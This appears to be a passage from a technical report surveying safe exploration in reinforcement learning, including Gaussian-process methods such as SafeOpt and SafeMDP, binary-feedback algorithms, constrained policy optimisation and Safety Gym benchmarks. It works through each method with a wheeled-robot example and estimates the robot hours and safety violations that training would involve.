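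How much protection is left after such an error depends on the method. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues offers none, because it permits every action once the system behaves in a way the abstraction does not include. Their game counts any such behaviour as a win for the controller, since the proof does not cover it. An engineer who uses one of these shields should therefore add an alarm and a fallback policy for that case. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. They demonstrate this recovery in numerical examples.

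Fisac and colleagues try to notice the error before it matters. Their filter compares the disturbances it observes with the bound it assumed, and it takes over when the two begin to disagree, even if the robot is still well inside the safe set. If the true disturbance at the present state lies a distance $m$ inside the bound, the bound stays valid for at least

$$\Delta t=\frac{m}{(L_d+L_{\hat{\mathcal D}})\,C_f}$$

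seconds, where $L_d$ and $L_{\hat{\mathcal D}}$ limit how sharply the disturbance and its bound can change from place to place, and $C_f$ limits how fast the state can move. To test the idea, they switched on a fan beneath the learning quadrotor, a disturbance that it had never met and that the model did not include. With the check, the drone backed away from the disturbed region. Without it, the fan could drive the drone into the ground even though the safety controller was running.

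## Proofs for a safety function that must be measured

The filters described so far compute whether an action is safe before the robot takes it. A robot that can measure $g$ only where it stands has to rely on a limit on how sharply $g$ changes from one place to the next. Several methods use such a limit to prove safety during training. They also need a safe starting point and, in most cases, exact dynamics.

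### What one reading certifies

Suppose the wheeled robot is on an unfamiliar floor. Let $g$ be the grip under its wheels minus the least grip it needs, in arbitrary units, and suppose for now that the sensor is exact. The robot measures $g=0.8$ at the start. The designer has supplied a *Lipschitz constant* of $L=2$, meaning that $g$ changes by at most 2 per metre. At a distance of $x$ metres, $g$ is at least $0.8-2x$, so every spot within 0.4 m is safe. The robot drives 0.3 m forward and measures $g=0.5$. Every spot within $0.5/2=0.25$ m of its new position is therefore safe, so the robot may now go as far as 0.55 m from the start in that direction.

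With a bound of 4 instead of 2, the first reading certifies only 0.2 m, so the robot is not allowed to drive to the 0.3 m mark. If it drives 0.2 m and reads 0.6 there, it can extend the safe region to 0.35 m, which is still less than one reading certified with the smaller bound.

A bound that is too high only slows the robot down, but one that is too low invalidates the safety guarantee. Suppose the designer chose a bound of 2, but the floor is wet beyond the 0.3 m mark and $g$ falls there by 4 per metre. Then $g$ reaches zero at 0.425 m, although the robot has certified the floor as safe up to 0.55 m. If the robot drives to 0.5 m, $g$ is −0.3 and the wheels slip. The robot could not have predicted this from its readings, because $g$ fell by only 1 per metre between the two places it measured. Estimating $L$ from the robot's own data has the same weakness, since the data come only from ground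 it has already certified.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) extended this reasoning to noisy readings with an algorithm called SafeOpt. In each round, SafeOpt picks one *decision* $x$ from a finite list, tries it and receives a noisy score. A decision could be a treatment for a patient or a set of controller parameters. The score measures both performance and safety, and the true score of every decision SafeOpt tries must be at or above a threshold. The algorithm works as follows, where $g(x)$ is the true score minus the threshold.

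1. The designer supplies a *safe seed* $S_0$, at least one decision that is known to be safe.
2. A Gaussian process turns the scores so far into a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every decision. The error band is $\mu(x)\pm\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma(x)$, where $\beta_t$ sets its width in round $t$. SafeOpt keeps only the part of the band that agrees with all earlier bands, so the lower end $l_t(x)$ never falls and the upper end $u_t(x)$ never rises.
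3. SafeOpt certifies every decision close enough to one that it has already certified:

$$S_t=\{x' : l_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge 0\ \text{for some } x\in S_{t-1}\},$$

where $d$ is the distance between two decisions.

4. Among the certified decisions, it looks for *expanders*, which would certify something new if their true value were as high as $u_t$, and for *potential maximisers*, which might still be the best decision.
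5. It tries whichever of these has the widest error band, and returns to step 2.

In the floor example, suppose noise leaves an error band of 0.6 to 1.0 at the starting point. SafeOpt uses the lower end and certifies 0.3 m instead of 0.4 m. If the true value were 1.0, SafeOpt could certify 0.5 m, so the starting point is an expander and worth measuring again.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe, and that after $t^*$ trials the algorithm can name a decision within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it could safely reach. Here $t^*$ is the smallest whole number for which

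$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\gamma_{t^*}}\ \ge\ \frac{C\,(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\bar R_0(S_0)$ is the set of decisions that exact readings could certify from the seed, $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ readings can reveal about the function, and $C$ depends on the noise. Halving $\varepsilon$ raises this bound at least fourfold. The guarantee does not cover the best decision overall. If a strip of wet floor separates the robot from a better area, no chain of certified spots leads across it.

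The proof also requires a wide enough error band. Sui and colleagues set $\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)$, which makes the band very wide. Here $B$ is a known limit on how irregular the function is, as measured by the Gaussian process's *kernel*, the formula that sets how strongly values at nearby points are correlated. Suppose a single reading has a noise of 0.1 and the robot keeps measuring at one spot until the band is ±0.2. With $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma_t$ as low as 1, the formula requires about 280,000 readings, or almost four hours at 20 readings a second. Most of these readings are needed only because the proof is loose, and later proofs require far fewer.

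Sui and colleagues note that SafeOpt can also certify a decision directly when the lower end of its error band is above the threshold, so in practice it can do without $L$. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* also relies directly on the Gaussian process, and criticises the usual reliance on smoothness assumptions because it adds a critical setting that somebody has to choose. In both cases, safety depends on the kernel, which also encodes an assumption about smoothness.

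SafeOpt was very unlikely to try an unsafe decision on random functions that fitted its assumptions. Sui and colleagues also ran it on recorded film ratings, with the average rating as the safety threshold, and it occasionally recommended a film that the user had rated below it. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real flying robot.

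### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can jump from any decision it has certified as safe to any other, but a robot exploring terrain has to drive to the next spot, and every spot on the way must be safe. The robot may also reach a safe spot that it cannot leave safely, such as the flat bottom of a crater with steep walls.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) drops the common assumption that an agent can recover from any state. The paper allows uncertain dynamics, but shows that restricting exploration to policies with guaranteed safety is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Its algorithm searches only some of the safe policies and may miss the best ones.

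SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, makes the problem easier by assuming a finite list of states and known, deterministic dynamics. It starts from SafeOpt's certified set $S_t$ and keeps only the states that pass two further tests:

$$\hat S_t = S_t\,\cap\,R_{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1})\,\cap\,\bar R_{\text{ret}}(S_t,\hat S_{t-1}).$$

$R_{\text{reach}}$ contains the previous set $\hat S_{t-1}$ and the states that the robot can enter from it in one action. $\bar R_{\text{ret}}$ contains the states from which the robot can return to the previous set, in any number of actions, through certified states only. The robot then picks the expander with the widest error band and drives there by the shortest safe route.

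Both tests require known dynamics, because the robot has to plan the route back before it leaves. If a wheel sometimes slips and the robot ends up in a different square, its return is no longer certain and the theorem does not apply. Turchetta and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the safety function can represent the uncertainty about the environment. In their Mars simulation, the dynamics are those of flat ground, where the robot can reach every neighbouring square, and only $g$ depends on the unknown slopes.

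Their theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot never enters an unsafe state and eventually certifies every state it can safely reach, to within an accuracy $\varepsilon$. The number of measurements has a finite bound like SafeOpt's, but it doesn't count the driving between measurements, which Turchetta and colleagues expect to take many more steps. Always choosing the most uncertain spot makes each measurement as informative as possible, but it can send the robot back and forth across ground it has already explored.

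The simulation used a 120 by 70 metre area of Martian terrain, divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety limit was 25 degrees. Within 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without taking an unsafe action. A version without the return test soon got stuck, and a version without the slope limit drove over the edge of a crater.

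The theorem does not cover this run. Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta_t$ at 2, which makes the error band about 1.4 standard deviations on each side. Even if the Gaussian process is correct, the true value at a given point lies below this band about 8% of the time. They also used the band instead of $L$ to certify states, and tuned the Gaussian process to get both safety and adequate exploration. The experiment shows that the return test matters, but they had to relax the proof's requirements to explore at a useful rate.

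### When the reward is unknown too

SafeMDP explores to learn which states are safe, without optimising reward. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the safest policy is often to stay still. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, learns both the safety function and the reward from measurements, using a Gaussian process for each. It first expands the region certified as safe, then maximises reward inside it. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* had already used this order for decisions without states.

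SNO-MDP keeps two sets of states. The robot may enter only the *pessimistic* set, which contains states that are safe with high probability and pass the reach and return tests. The *optimistic* set contains every state that might still be safe. States outside it are unsafe with high probability, so the robot does not need to measure them.

Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the robot stays safe and ends with a near-optimal policy. Their proof needs the same assumptions as SafeMDP (a safe seed, known deterministic dynamics and limits on how sharply $g$ can change), plus a smoothness assumption for the reward. Because learning all of the safe region first can waste time on ground with little reward, they add a variant that ends this phase early and keeps both guarantees. Their formula for the error band also omits SafeOpt's factor of 300 and cubed logarithm, so it requires far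 fewer readings.

### A weaker smoothness assumption

A more recent algorithm needs neither a Gaussian process nor the limit $B$. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, estimate $g$ at a state by a weighted average of the readings within a distance $\lambda$ of it. Their algorithm, Colsafe-MDP, updates this average in constant time, whereas the computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings. The error band around the average has a half-width of

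$$L\lambda+\frac{\sigma}{\kappa}\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\frac{2|\mathcal S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+\nu}\Big)}\,\sqrt{1+\nu},$$

where $\sigma$ is now a bound on the noise, $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, and $\kappa$ and $\nu$ are the sums of the weights and of their squares. If all nearby readings have equal weight, both sums are simply the number of readings.

Suppose the robot on the unfamiliar floor averages readings within 10 cm, with $L=2$, a noise of 0.1, 2,500 squares and a 5% chance of failure. The term $L\lambda$ is 0.2, and 28 readings bring the other term just below 0.1. If the average is 0.8, the lower end of the band is about 0.5 and the robot can certify 0.25 m around the spot. An exact sensor would have certified 0.4 m from one reading. More readings do not reduce $L\lambda$, so even with unlimited readings the robot could certify no more than 0.3 m. Averaging over a smaller area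 would reduce $L\lambda$ but leave fewer readings to average.

Murali and colleagues prove that their algorithm stays safe with high probability and converges to a near-optimal policy. They report that on simulated grids and Martian terrain data, it found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, in a fraction of the computing time and without a safety violation. The theorem still requires a safe seed, known deterministic dynamics and a known $L$. They argue that $L$ is easier to estimate from data than the limit it replaces. That may be true, but an estimate from safe ground can still miss a wet patch beyond it.

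### When the feedback is only yes or no

Many safety judgements come from people, who can more easily call an action safe or unsafe than give it a number. Suppose the robot's owner labels the starting spot "safe" in place of a grip sensor reading. The label shows only that $g$ is at least zero there, so $g$ could be exactly zero. With $L=2$, the label therefore certifies a distance of only $0/2=0$ m. To certify nearby spots, the proof needs a known positive safety margin, which a yes-or-no label does not provide.

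*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) illustrates the same problem with a straight boundary between safe and unsafe actions. If a learner has one cluster of examples labelled safe and another labelled unsafe, the boundary could lie anywhere between them. If the examples come with numerical safety measurements instead, even noisy ones, the learner can fit a line and find where it crosses zero.

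SABRE replaces the missing numbers with a list of candidate safety functions that must include the true one. The list can be infinite, such as all straight boundaries in a given set of features. SABRE discards every candidate that contradicts a label, and permits an action only if all the remaining candidates classify it as safe. Between episodes, it obtains labels for actions that the remaining candidates classify differently.

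The owner can label any action in a state the robot has seen, including actions the robot did not take. This lets the robot learn that driving off the top stair is unsafe without trying it. Suppose the candidates have the form "safe up to $b$ metres from the charging dock" and each action moves the robot one metre. If the robot has reached the 2 m mark and the owner labels the next metre safe, $b$ is at least 3, so the robot may drive to 3 m and ask again. SABRE runs one round of exploration for each step of an episode. In each round, it rewards an ordinary learning algorithm for reaching states where the candidates disagree. It optimises the real reward only after the last round.

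SABRE does not require known dynamics. Instead, it requires a policy that is safe in every state, such as not moving, and a learning algorithm with its own guarantee of finding good policies in that type of environment. Under these assumptions, SABRE never takes an unsafe action, with certainty instead of high probability. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its final policy is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe one. Apart from logarithms and factors for the complexity of the environment and the candidate list, the bounds for episodes of $H$ steps with $A$ possible actions are

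$$n_{\text{labels}}\sim A\,H^2,\qquad n_{\text{episodes}}\sim \frac{H^4}{\varepsilon}+H\,n_{\text{Alg}},$$

where $n_{\text{Alg}}$ is the number of episodes that the underlying algorithm needs to solve the task to an accuracy of $\varepsilon/H^2$.

Doubling the length of an episode therefore multiplies the bound on labels by 4 and the first part of the bound on episodes by 16, so the theorem does much more to limit the owner's labeling time than the robot's running time. For an environment with a finite list of states and one standard learning algorithm, Bennett and colleagues obtain a total that grows with $H^8$, which doubling the length multiplies by 256. These are upper limits, and the algorithm may need much less, but even a ten-second episode has 200 steps on a robot running at 20 Hz.

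The simulated test was small, with four actions and episodes of five steps. Over 7,000 episodes, SABRE reached a near-optimal reward without taking an unsafe action and queried labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. At 20 Hz, those episodes would amount to about half an hour of motion, but a physical robot would have to return to the start 7,000 times. Bennett and colleagues call it a major limitation that the list of candidate safety functions must include the true one. If it doesn't, all the remaining candidates can classify an unsafe action as safe.

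### When no action is always safe

Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, object to SABRE's other assumption, that a safe action exists in every state. Their counterexample is a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, is designed to keep the agent out of such states, even though the dynamics are random and unknown.

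LoBiSaRL assumes that the probability of an action being safe is $\mu(\phi(s,a)^{\top}w)$. The designer supplies the features $\phi$, which might include speed and distance to the wall, and the agent learns the weights $w$ from labels. The function $\mu$, usually the S-shaped logistic curve, turns the safety score $\phi(s,a)^{\top}w$ into a probability. The designer also supplies a *conservative policy* that limits how far the state can move in one step, such as driving at a low constant speed.

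The agent computes a lower bound $\ell(s_t,a_t)$ on the safety score of its next action. It then subtracts the most that the score could fall by the end of the episode at step $T$:

$$\ell(s_t,a_t)-L_1\Big\{L_2(T-t)+(L_3-1)x_t+L_3\sum_{\tau=t+1}^{T-1}x_\tau+x_T\Big\}\ \ge\ z.$$

Here $x_\tau$ limits how far the action at step $\tau$ may differ from the conservative one, and $z$ is the lowest acceptable score. The constants combine the designer's limits on how sharply the features and the conservative policy can change and on how far the state can move. Larger differences from the conservative action shrink the margin faster, but the $L_2$ term shrinks it at every step, even if the agent follows the conservative policy exactly.

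Suppose this term lowers the score by 0.02 per step. Over a run of 200 steps, or ten seconds at 20 Hz, the robot loses about 4 points. For the whole run to be safe with probability 95%, each step must be safe with a probability of about 0.9997, which corresponds to a score of 8.3 on the logistic curve. The robot therefore has to start with a score of at least 12.3, where the chance of an unsafe step is less than 1 in 200,000. It can do without exact dynamics only if it starts with a very large margin, and the margin it needs grows with the length of the run.

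If the condition holds and the estimated weights are within their error band, the theorem guarantees that the rest of the episode is safe with a chosen probability. The weights are themselves within that band only with high probability. Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL on 100 random grids of 20 by 20 squares, where a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time. LoBiSaRL took no unsafe actions and earned 76% of the reward of an agent that ignored safety. An agent that checked only the next step earned 86%, but took 3.3 unsafe actions on average. The test favoured LoBiSaRL in one respect, because the safety labels came from the kind of model it assumes.

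### Stopping when nothing is certified

An algorithm from 2023 called MASE handles the same difficulty with an emergency stop. When the agent has no action that it can certify, it ends the episode instead of taking a risk. The survey of constraint formulations by Wachi and colleagues gives the problem that MASE solves as

$$\Pr\big[c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi_t\big]=1\quad\text{at every step } t,$$

where the cost limit $\xi_t$ can change over time, as a speed limit does along a road. The limit can also keep track of a safety budget. If a robot has a total budget of 5 and has already used 3, setting $\xi_t=2$ prevents the next action from exceeding the budget. A limit on total cost, which the robot must meet in every run, thus becomes a check at each step. The survey lists MASE among the algorithms with guarantees of both safety during training and near-optimal reward.

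Somebody must know that the emergency stop is safe. Bennett and colleagues say SABRE's always-safe policy could be to end the episode early, so the objection about the car and the wall applies here too. Each stop also shortens an episode, so a physical robot collects less data between resets.

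## Simulation experiments and the amount of data they use

Many researchers give the agent only a cost after each step, without a formula for safety or a smoothness bound. The agent trains a neural network to collect reward while keeping the total cost within a safety limit. Neural networks can control legged robots with dozens of state variables, which are far too many for a grid. But the agent has to do unsafe things to learn that they are unsafe, and it often needs millions of steps, so researchers run most of these experiments in simulators.

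### Lagrangian methods

Lagrangian methods, which train an ordinary agent on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, adjust the multiplier $\lambda$ after each batch of experience. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the adjustment, in slightly different notation, as

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

where $J_C(\pi_k)$ is the average total cost per episode, $d$ the budget and $\alpha$ a learning rate.

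Suppose the wheeled robot is allowed 25 unsafe steps per episode and has only two policies to choose from. One stays close to the wall and earns a reward of 300, with 80 unsafe steps per episode. The other keeps its distance and earns 180, with 20 unsafe steps. Staying close to the wall is the better choice until $\lambda$ reaches 2. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and $\alpha=0.01$, it rises by 0.55 per batch, so the robot stays close to the wall for four batches. If each batch has 30 episodes, the robot takes 9,600 unsafe steps in those four batches, and only 3,000 were allowed.

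The robot then keeps its distance from the wall, and because its cost is now below the limit, $\lambda$ falls by 0.05 per batch. Five batches later, the robot returns to the wall, and from then on it does so in every twelfth batch. Its long-run average cost is exactly 25 per episode, although no single batch has that cost. A neural network can learn a policy between these two, which makes the swings smaller, but the multiplier still rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

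Starting with a high multiplier helps only partly. When Achiam and colleagues tried a starting value of 1,000 on a simple simulated robot, the robot stayed within its cost limit, but its reward could fall substantially. They also point out that a cautious start does not protect an agent that later learns something new. In one of their tasks, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. The Lagrangian agent roughly kept to its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could increase.

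Fixing the penalty in advance is worse. On the same task, a robot trained with a penalty of 1 per unit of cost ignored the limit, and one trained with a penalty of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to meet the limit, not just the last one. The difficulty is that an algorithm cannot know what a new policy will cost without running it. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimisation or CPO, estimates the cost from data that the current policy has already collected, and keeps the new policy close to the current one so that the estimate stays roughly right. Each update solves

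$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The averages run over the states the old policy visited and the actions the new policy would take there. The *cost advantage* $A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is the extra total cost the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the old policy, compared with following the old policy from the start. $A^{\pi_k}$ is the same quantity for reward. The last condition defines a *trust region*, where $\bar D_{KL}$ measures how much the action probabilities of the two policies differ on average and $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed.

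The estimate is imperfect because the new policy will visit somewhat different states. Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting error:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy, positive or negative, in any state.

This bound is very loose at the settings they used. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.995$, the fraction equals about 5,600 times $\epsilon_C$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-0.995)=200$. With a budget of 10, the bound is below this maximum only if $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.034, which means that the new policy's actions may not change the expected total cost by more than 0.034 on average in any state. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) correctly describes CPO as bounding the worst-case violation at each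 update, but the bound can be larger than the highest possible cost.

Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that keeps every policy within the limit if the first policy is within it. They did not use it in practice because its steps would be too small. The practical version of CPO solves a linear and quadratic approximation of the problem. If a bad update puts the policy over its limit, the ordinary update can sometimes bring it back. If the approximate problem has no solution, CPO makes an update that only reduces cost. As a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues add to the cost a learned prediction of how likely the agent is to enter an unsafe state soon, within 20 steps for the larger robots.

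"Constrained Policy Optimization" tests CPO in simulations, including one of a humanoid with 102 state variables. CPO kept costs close to the limit throughout training, while the Lagrangian method overshot the limit and overcorrected. The paper measures this mostly on the cost plus the added prediction, because the algorithm limits that sum. On the true cost alone, CPO came close to satisfying the limit without the prediction, and adding the prediction removed most of the remaining error.

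### Adding the budget to the state

Both methods limit the average cost over many runs. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim for a limit that holds in every run, with probability 1. They remove the constraint from the problem by adding it to the state and changing the objective. Without discounting, the idea comes down to

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t-c(s_t,a_t),\qquad \tilde r_t=\begin{cases} r(s_t,a_t) & \text{if } z_t\ge 0\\ -n & \text{if } z_t<0,\end{cases}$$

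where $z$ is the budget that remains and $n$ is a large penalty.

The policy can now depend on how much of the budget is left. A robot that has used none of its five permitted contacts can take the quick route along the wall, and after four contacts it can move further away. The start of this report described a policy that scrapes along the wall for 40 steps in one run out of ten. That policy no longer looks acceptable on average, because the agent receives the penalty in nearly all of those 40 steps.

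Sootla and colleagues stress that the change works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and that one trained policy can serve different budgets because the budget is an input. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends the approach to tasks without a final step, where the long-run average matters. Neither change makes the first weeks of learning safe, because an agent discovers the penalty for exceeding the budget by exceeding it, and will do so regularly until its policy has learned to use $z$.

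### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning algorithms. The company explained its aim with the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the design and the first results.

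Safety Gym has three robots. Point turns and moves on a flat surface, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs and twelve controls. Each robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box to a target. It must also avoid some mixture of forbidden circles on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The three robots, three kinds of task and two levels of clutter make 18 combinations with safety constraints, and nine more have none. The simulator rearranges the objects at the start of every episode, so the agent can't memorise a safe route.

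Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues allowed 25 unsafe steps per episode, so an agent can be unsafe in 2.5% of its steps and still satisfy the constraint. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds for each task.

The experiments compared CPO with two ordinary algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and with Lagrangian versions of both. TRPO uses the same kind of trust region as CPO but has no cost limit. PPO is a simpler algorithm related to TRPO, and it also ignores costs. The scores below are relative to PPO's. "Excess cost" is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the budget, and "cost rate" is the share of unsafe steps over the whole of training.

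| Algorithm | All 18 tasks: reward | All 18 tasks: excess cost | All 18 tasks: cost rate | Doggo: reward | Doggo: excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

The Lagrangian methods ended close to the budget but lost at least two thirds of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but missed the budget by a wide margin. This contradicts the results of Achiam and colleagues, even though Achiam worked on both papers. Ray and colleagues attribute the violations to approximation errors in CPO and conclude that the new tasks are harder than the old ones. They also tested a slightly different version of CPO, without the learned prediction of danger that had served as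 its safety margin.

No algorithm got the legged robot to do the tasks while staying within the cost limit. PPO learned to walk and do the tasks when it could ignore costs, and the Lagrangian agents stayed within the limit by making almost no progress on the tasks. Ray and colleagues published these scores as baselines for others to improve on. They warned that they had tuned the algorithms by hand, so the scores don't show the best each algorithm can do.

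They measure safety during training by the cost rate. They prefer it to a count of broken limits because every unsafe step adds to the risk, even one within the budget. They admit that the cost rate does not distinguish an agent with a steady cost from one whose cost varies widely around the same average.

Other groups have since extended Safety Gym. *GUARD* (2023) provides a single platform for comparing algorithms. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes tasks with several agents and tasks where the agent sees only camera images, and it comes with a library of 16 algorithms.

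### From steps to robot hours

Each simulated step corresponds to one control step on a robot, so the number of steps gives the minimum time a robot would need to collect the same data. In *Learn With Imagination*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) trained most of their simulated robots for 6 million steps each (200 rounds of 30,000). A physical robot running at 20 Hz would need 83 hours of uninterrupted motion for one such run.

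| Training run | Steps | Time at 20 Hz | Time at 60 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, most robots | 6 million | 83 hours | 28 hours |
| Safety Gym, Point or Car | 10 million | 139 hours | 46 hours |
| Achiam and colleagues, four-legged robot, first 350 updates | 35 million | 20 days | 7 days |
| Safety Gym, Doggo | 100 million | 58 days | 19 days |

These times exclude resets and repairs. At one violation per thousand steps, a run of 6 million steps contains 6,000 violations. If a person needs one minute to free and check the robot after each violation, this work takes 100 hours, longer than the training itself. In Safety Gym, an agent that met the budget exactly throughout 10 million steps would still take 250,000 unsafe steps.

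One run is also rarely enough. Three random seeds for a single Point task take 17 days at 20 Hz. Tuning settings such as the multiplier's learning rate on a robot requires more runs for each value tried. Achiam and colleagues, for example, tried two learning rates for the Lagrangian method and three values of one of CPO's settings.

PPO, TRPO and CPO need this much data largely because they collect a batch, use it for one round of updates and then discard it. In Safety Gym, a batch for the Point robot is 30,000 steps, so 25 minutes of driving would produce one new policy. Ray and colleagues note that an agent without a memory of past experience has to keep having unsafe experiences to keep learning from them. They therefore suggest research on algorithms that store and reuse old experience, and on algorithms that learn a model of the environment.

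### Learned corrections and safety critics

Another way to reduce violations is to learn a safety filter from data. The *safety layer* of Dalal and colleagues (2018) sits on top of the policy and corrects its output. It assumes that an action $a$ changes the safety measurement in a roughly linear way, so that the next value is about $g(s)+w(s)^{\top}a$, where a neural network supplies $w(s)$. The nearest action with a predicted value of at least zero is then

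$$a^{*}=a+\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{-\big(g(s)+w(s)^{\top}a\big)}{w(s)^{\top}w(s)}\Big)\,w(s).$$

For example, suppose the wheeled robot is 6 cm outside its safety margin around the wall and the control step is 0.05 s. Each metre per second of forward speed brings it 5 cm closer per step, so $w=-0.05$. If the agent selects 2 m/s, the predicted value is $0.06-0.10=-0.04$, and the formula lowers the speed to 1.2 m/s. The robot then arrives exactly at its margin. This is safe if the robot can stop completely at the next step, but a heavier robot would slide past the margin, because the layer predicts only one step ahead.

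The network that supplies $w$ must learn from earlier data, which must include movements near the danger for its predictions to be accurate there. Ray and colleagues add that such filters can be sensitive to how the designer expresses the actions. For example, measuring the turning rate in degrees instead of radians changes which safe action counts as the nearest.

A *safety critic* looks further ahead. It is a neural network that estimates the probability $Q(s,a)$ that the agent will eventually fail if it takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. With $c=1$ for a failure, which ends the episode, and $c=0$ otherwise, training pushes the network towards

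$$Q(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The agent rejects actions whose estimated risk is too high. A critic that underestimates the risk would approve dangerous actions, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020) train theirs to err towards caution. They call it a conservative safety critic.

Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, object that all such methods learn what is unsafe by comparing safe runs with unsafe ones, and so cannot avoid violations during training. They found that such methods needed at least 80 unsafe runs even on a simulated pendulum with two state variables. A very pessimistic critic would not solve this problem. If it starts by rating every action as dangerous, the agent can do nothing, and the evidence that some actions are safe has to come from a source other than the critic.

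Two of the methods that Luo and Ma tested, SQRL and Recovery RL, start from such evidence. SQRL trains its critic in advance, and Recovery RL adds a second policy for getting out of danger. Each received 40,000 steps of earlier data, half from random actions and half from a safe policy. Luo and Ma did not count the violations in those data. On three of the four tasks, both methods still had about as many unsafe runs as SAC, a standard algorithm whose only protection was a safe starting policy and a penalty for each failure.

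### Certificates that the agent learns

Luo and Ma's own algorithm, CRABS, avoids the need for unsafe examples because the designer tells it which states are unsafe. The agent has to learn the dynamics, and with them the states from which it can no longer avoid a failure. For this purpose it trains a *barrier certificate*, a function $h$ with the same role as the barrier functions described earlier, but tied to one particular policy. The certificate must meet three conditions:

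1. $h$ is at least zero in the starting state.
2. $h$ is negative in every unsafe state.
3. From any state where $h$ is at least zero, the policy leads only to states where $h$ is again at least zero.

A neural network could easily break the first two conditions during training, so Luo and Ma build them into the formula:

$$h(s)=1-\log\!\big(1+e^{f(s)-f(s_0)}\big)-B(s).$$

Here $f$ is the network, $s_0$ is the starting state, and $B$ is a hand-designed function that is close to zero in safe states and above 1 in unsafe ones. At $s_0$, the two $f$ terms cancel and $h$ is about $1-\log 2\approx0.31$. In an unsafe state, $B$ alone makes $h$ negative. The first two conditions therefore hold whatever the network computes, and only the third has to be learned.

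To check the third condition, the agent needs to predict where its policy will take it. CRABS trains five neural networks on the data collected so far and treats their predictions as the range of possible next states. It then searches for counterexamples, which are states inside the certified set where at least one network predicts that the agent will leave the set. The search keeps 10,000 candidate states, and training changes $h$ until the worst of them no longer break the condition.

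During exploration, the agent draws 100 noisy variations of its policy's action and takes one that the certificate accepts. If the certificate accepts none, the agent takes the policy's own action. The new data improve the five networks and bring their predictions closer together, so the certified set can grow.

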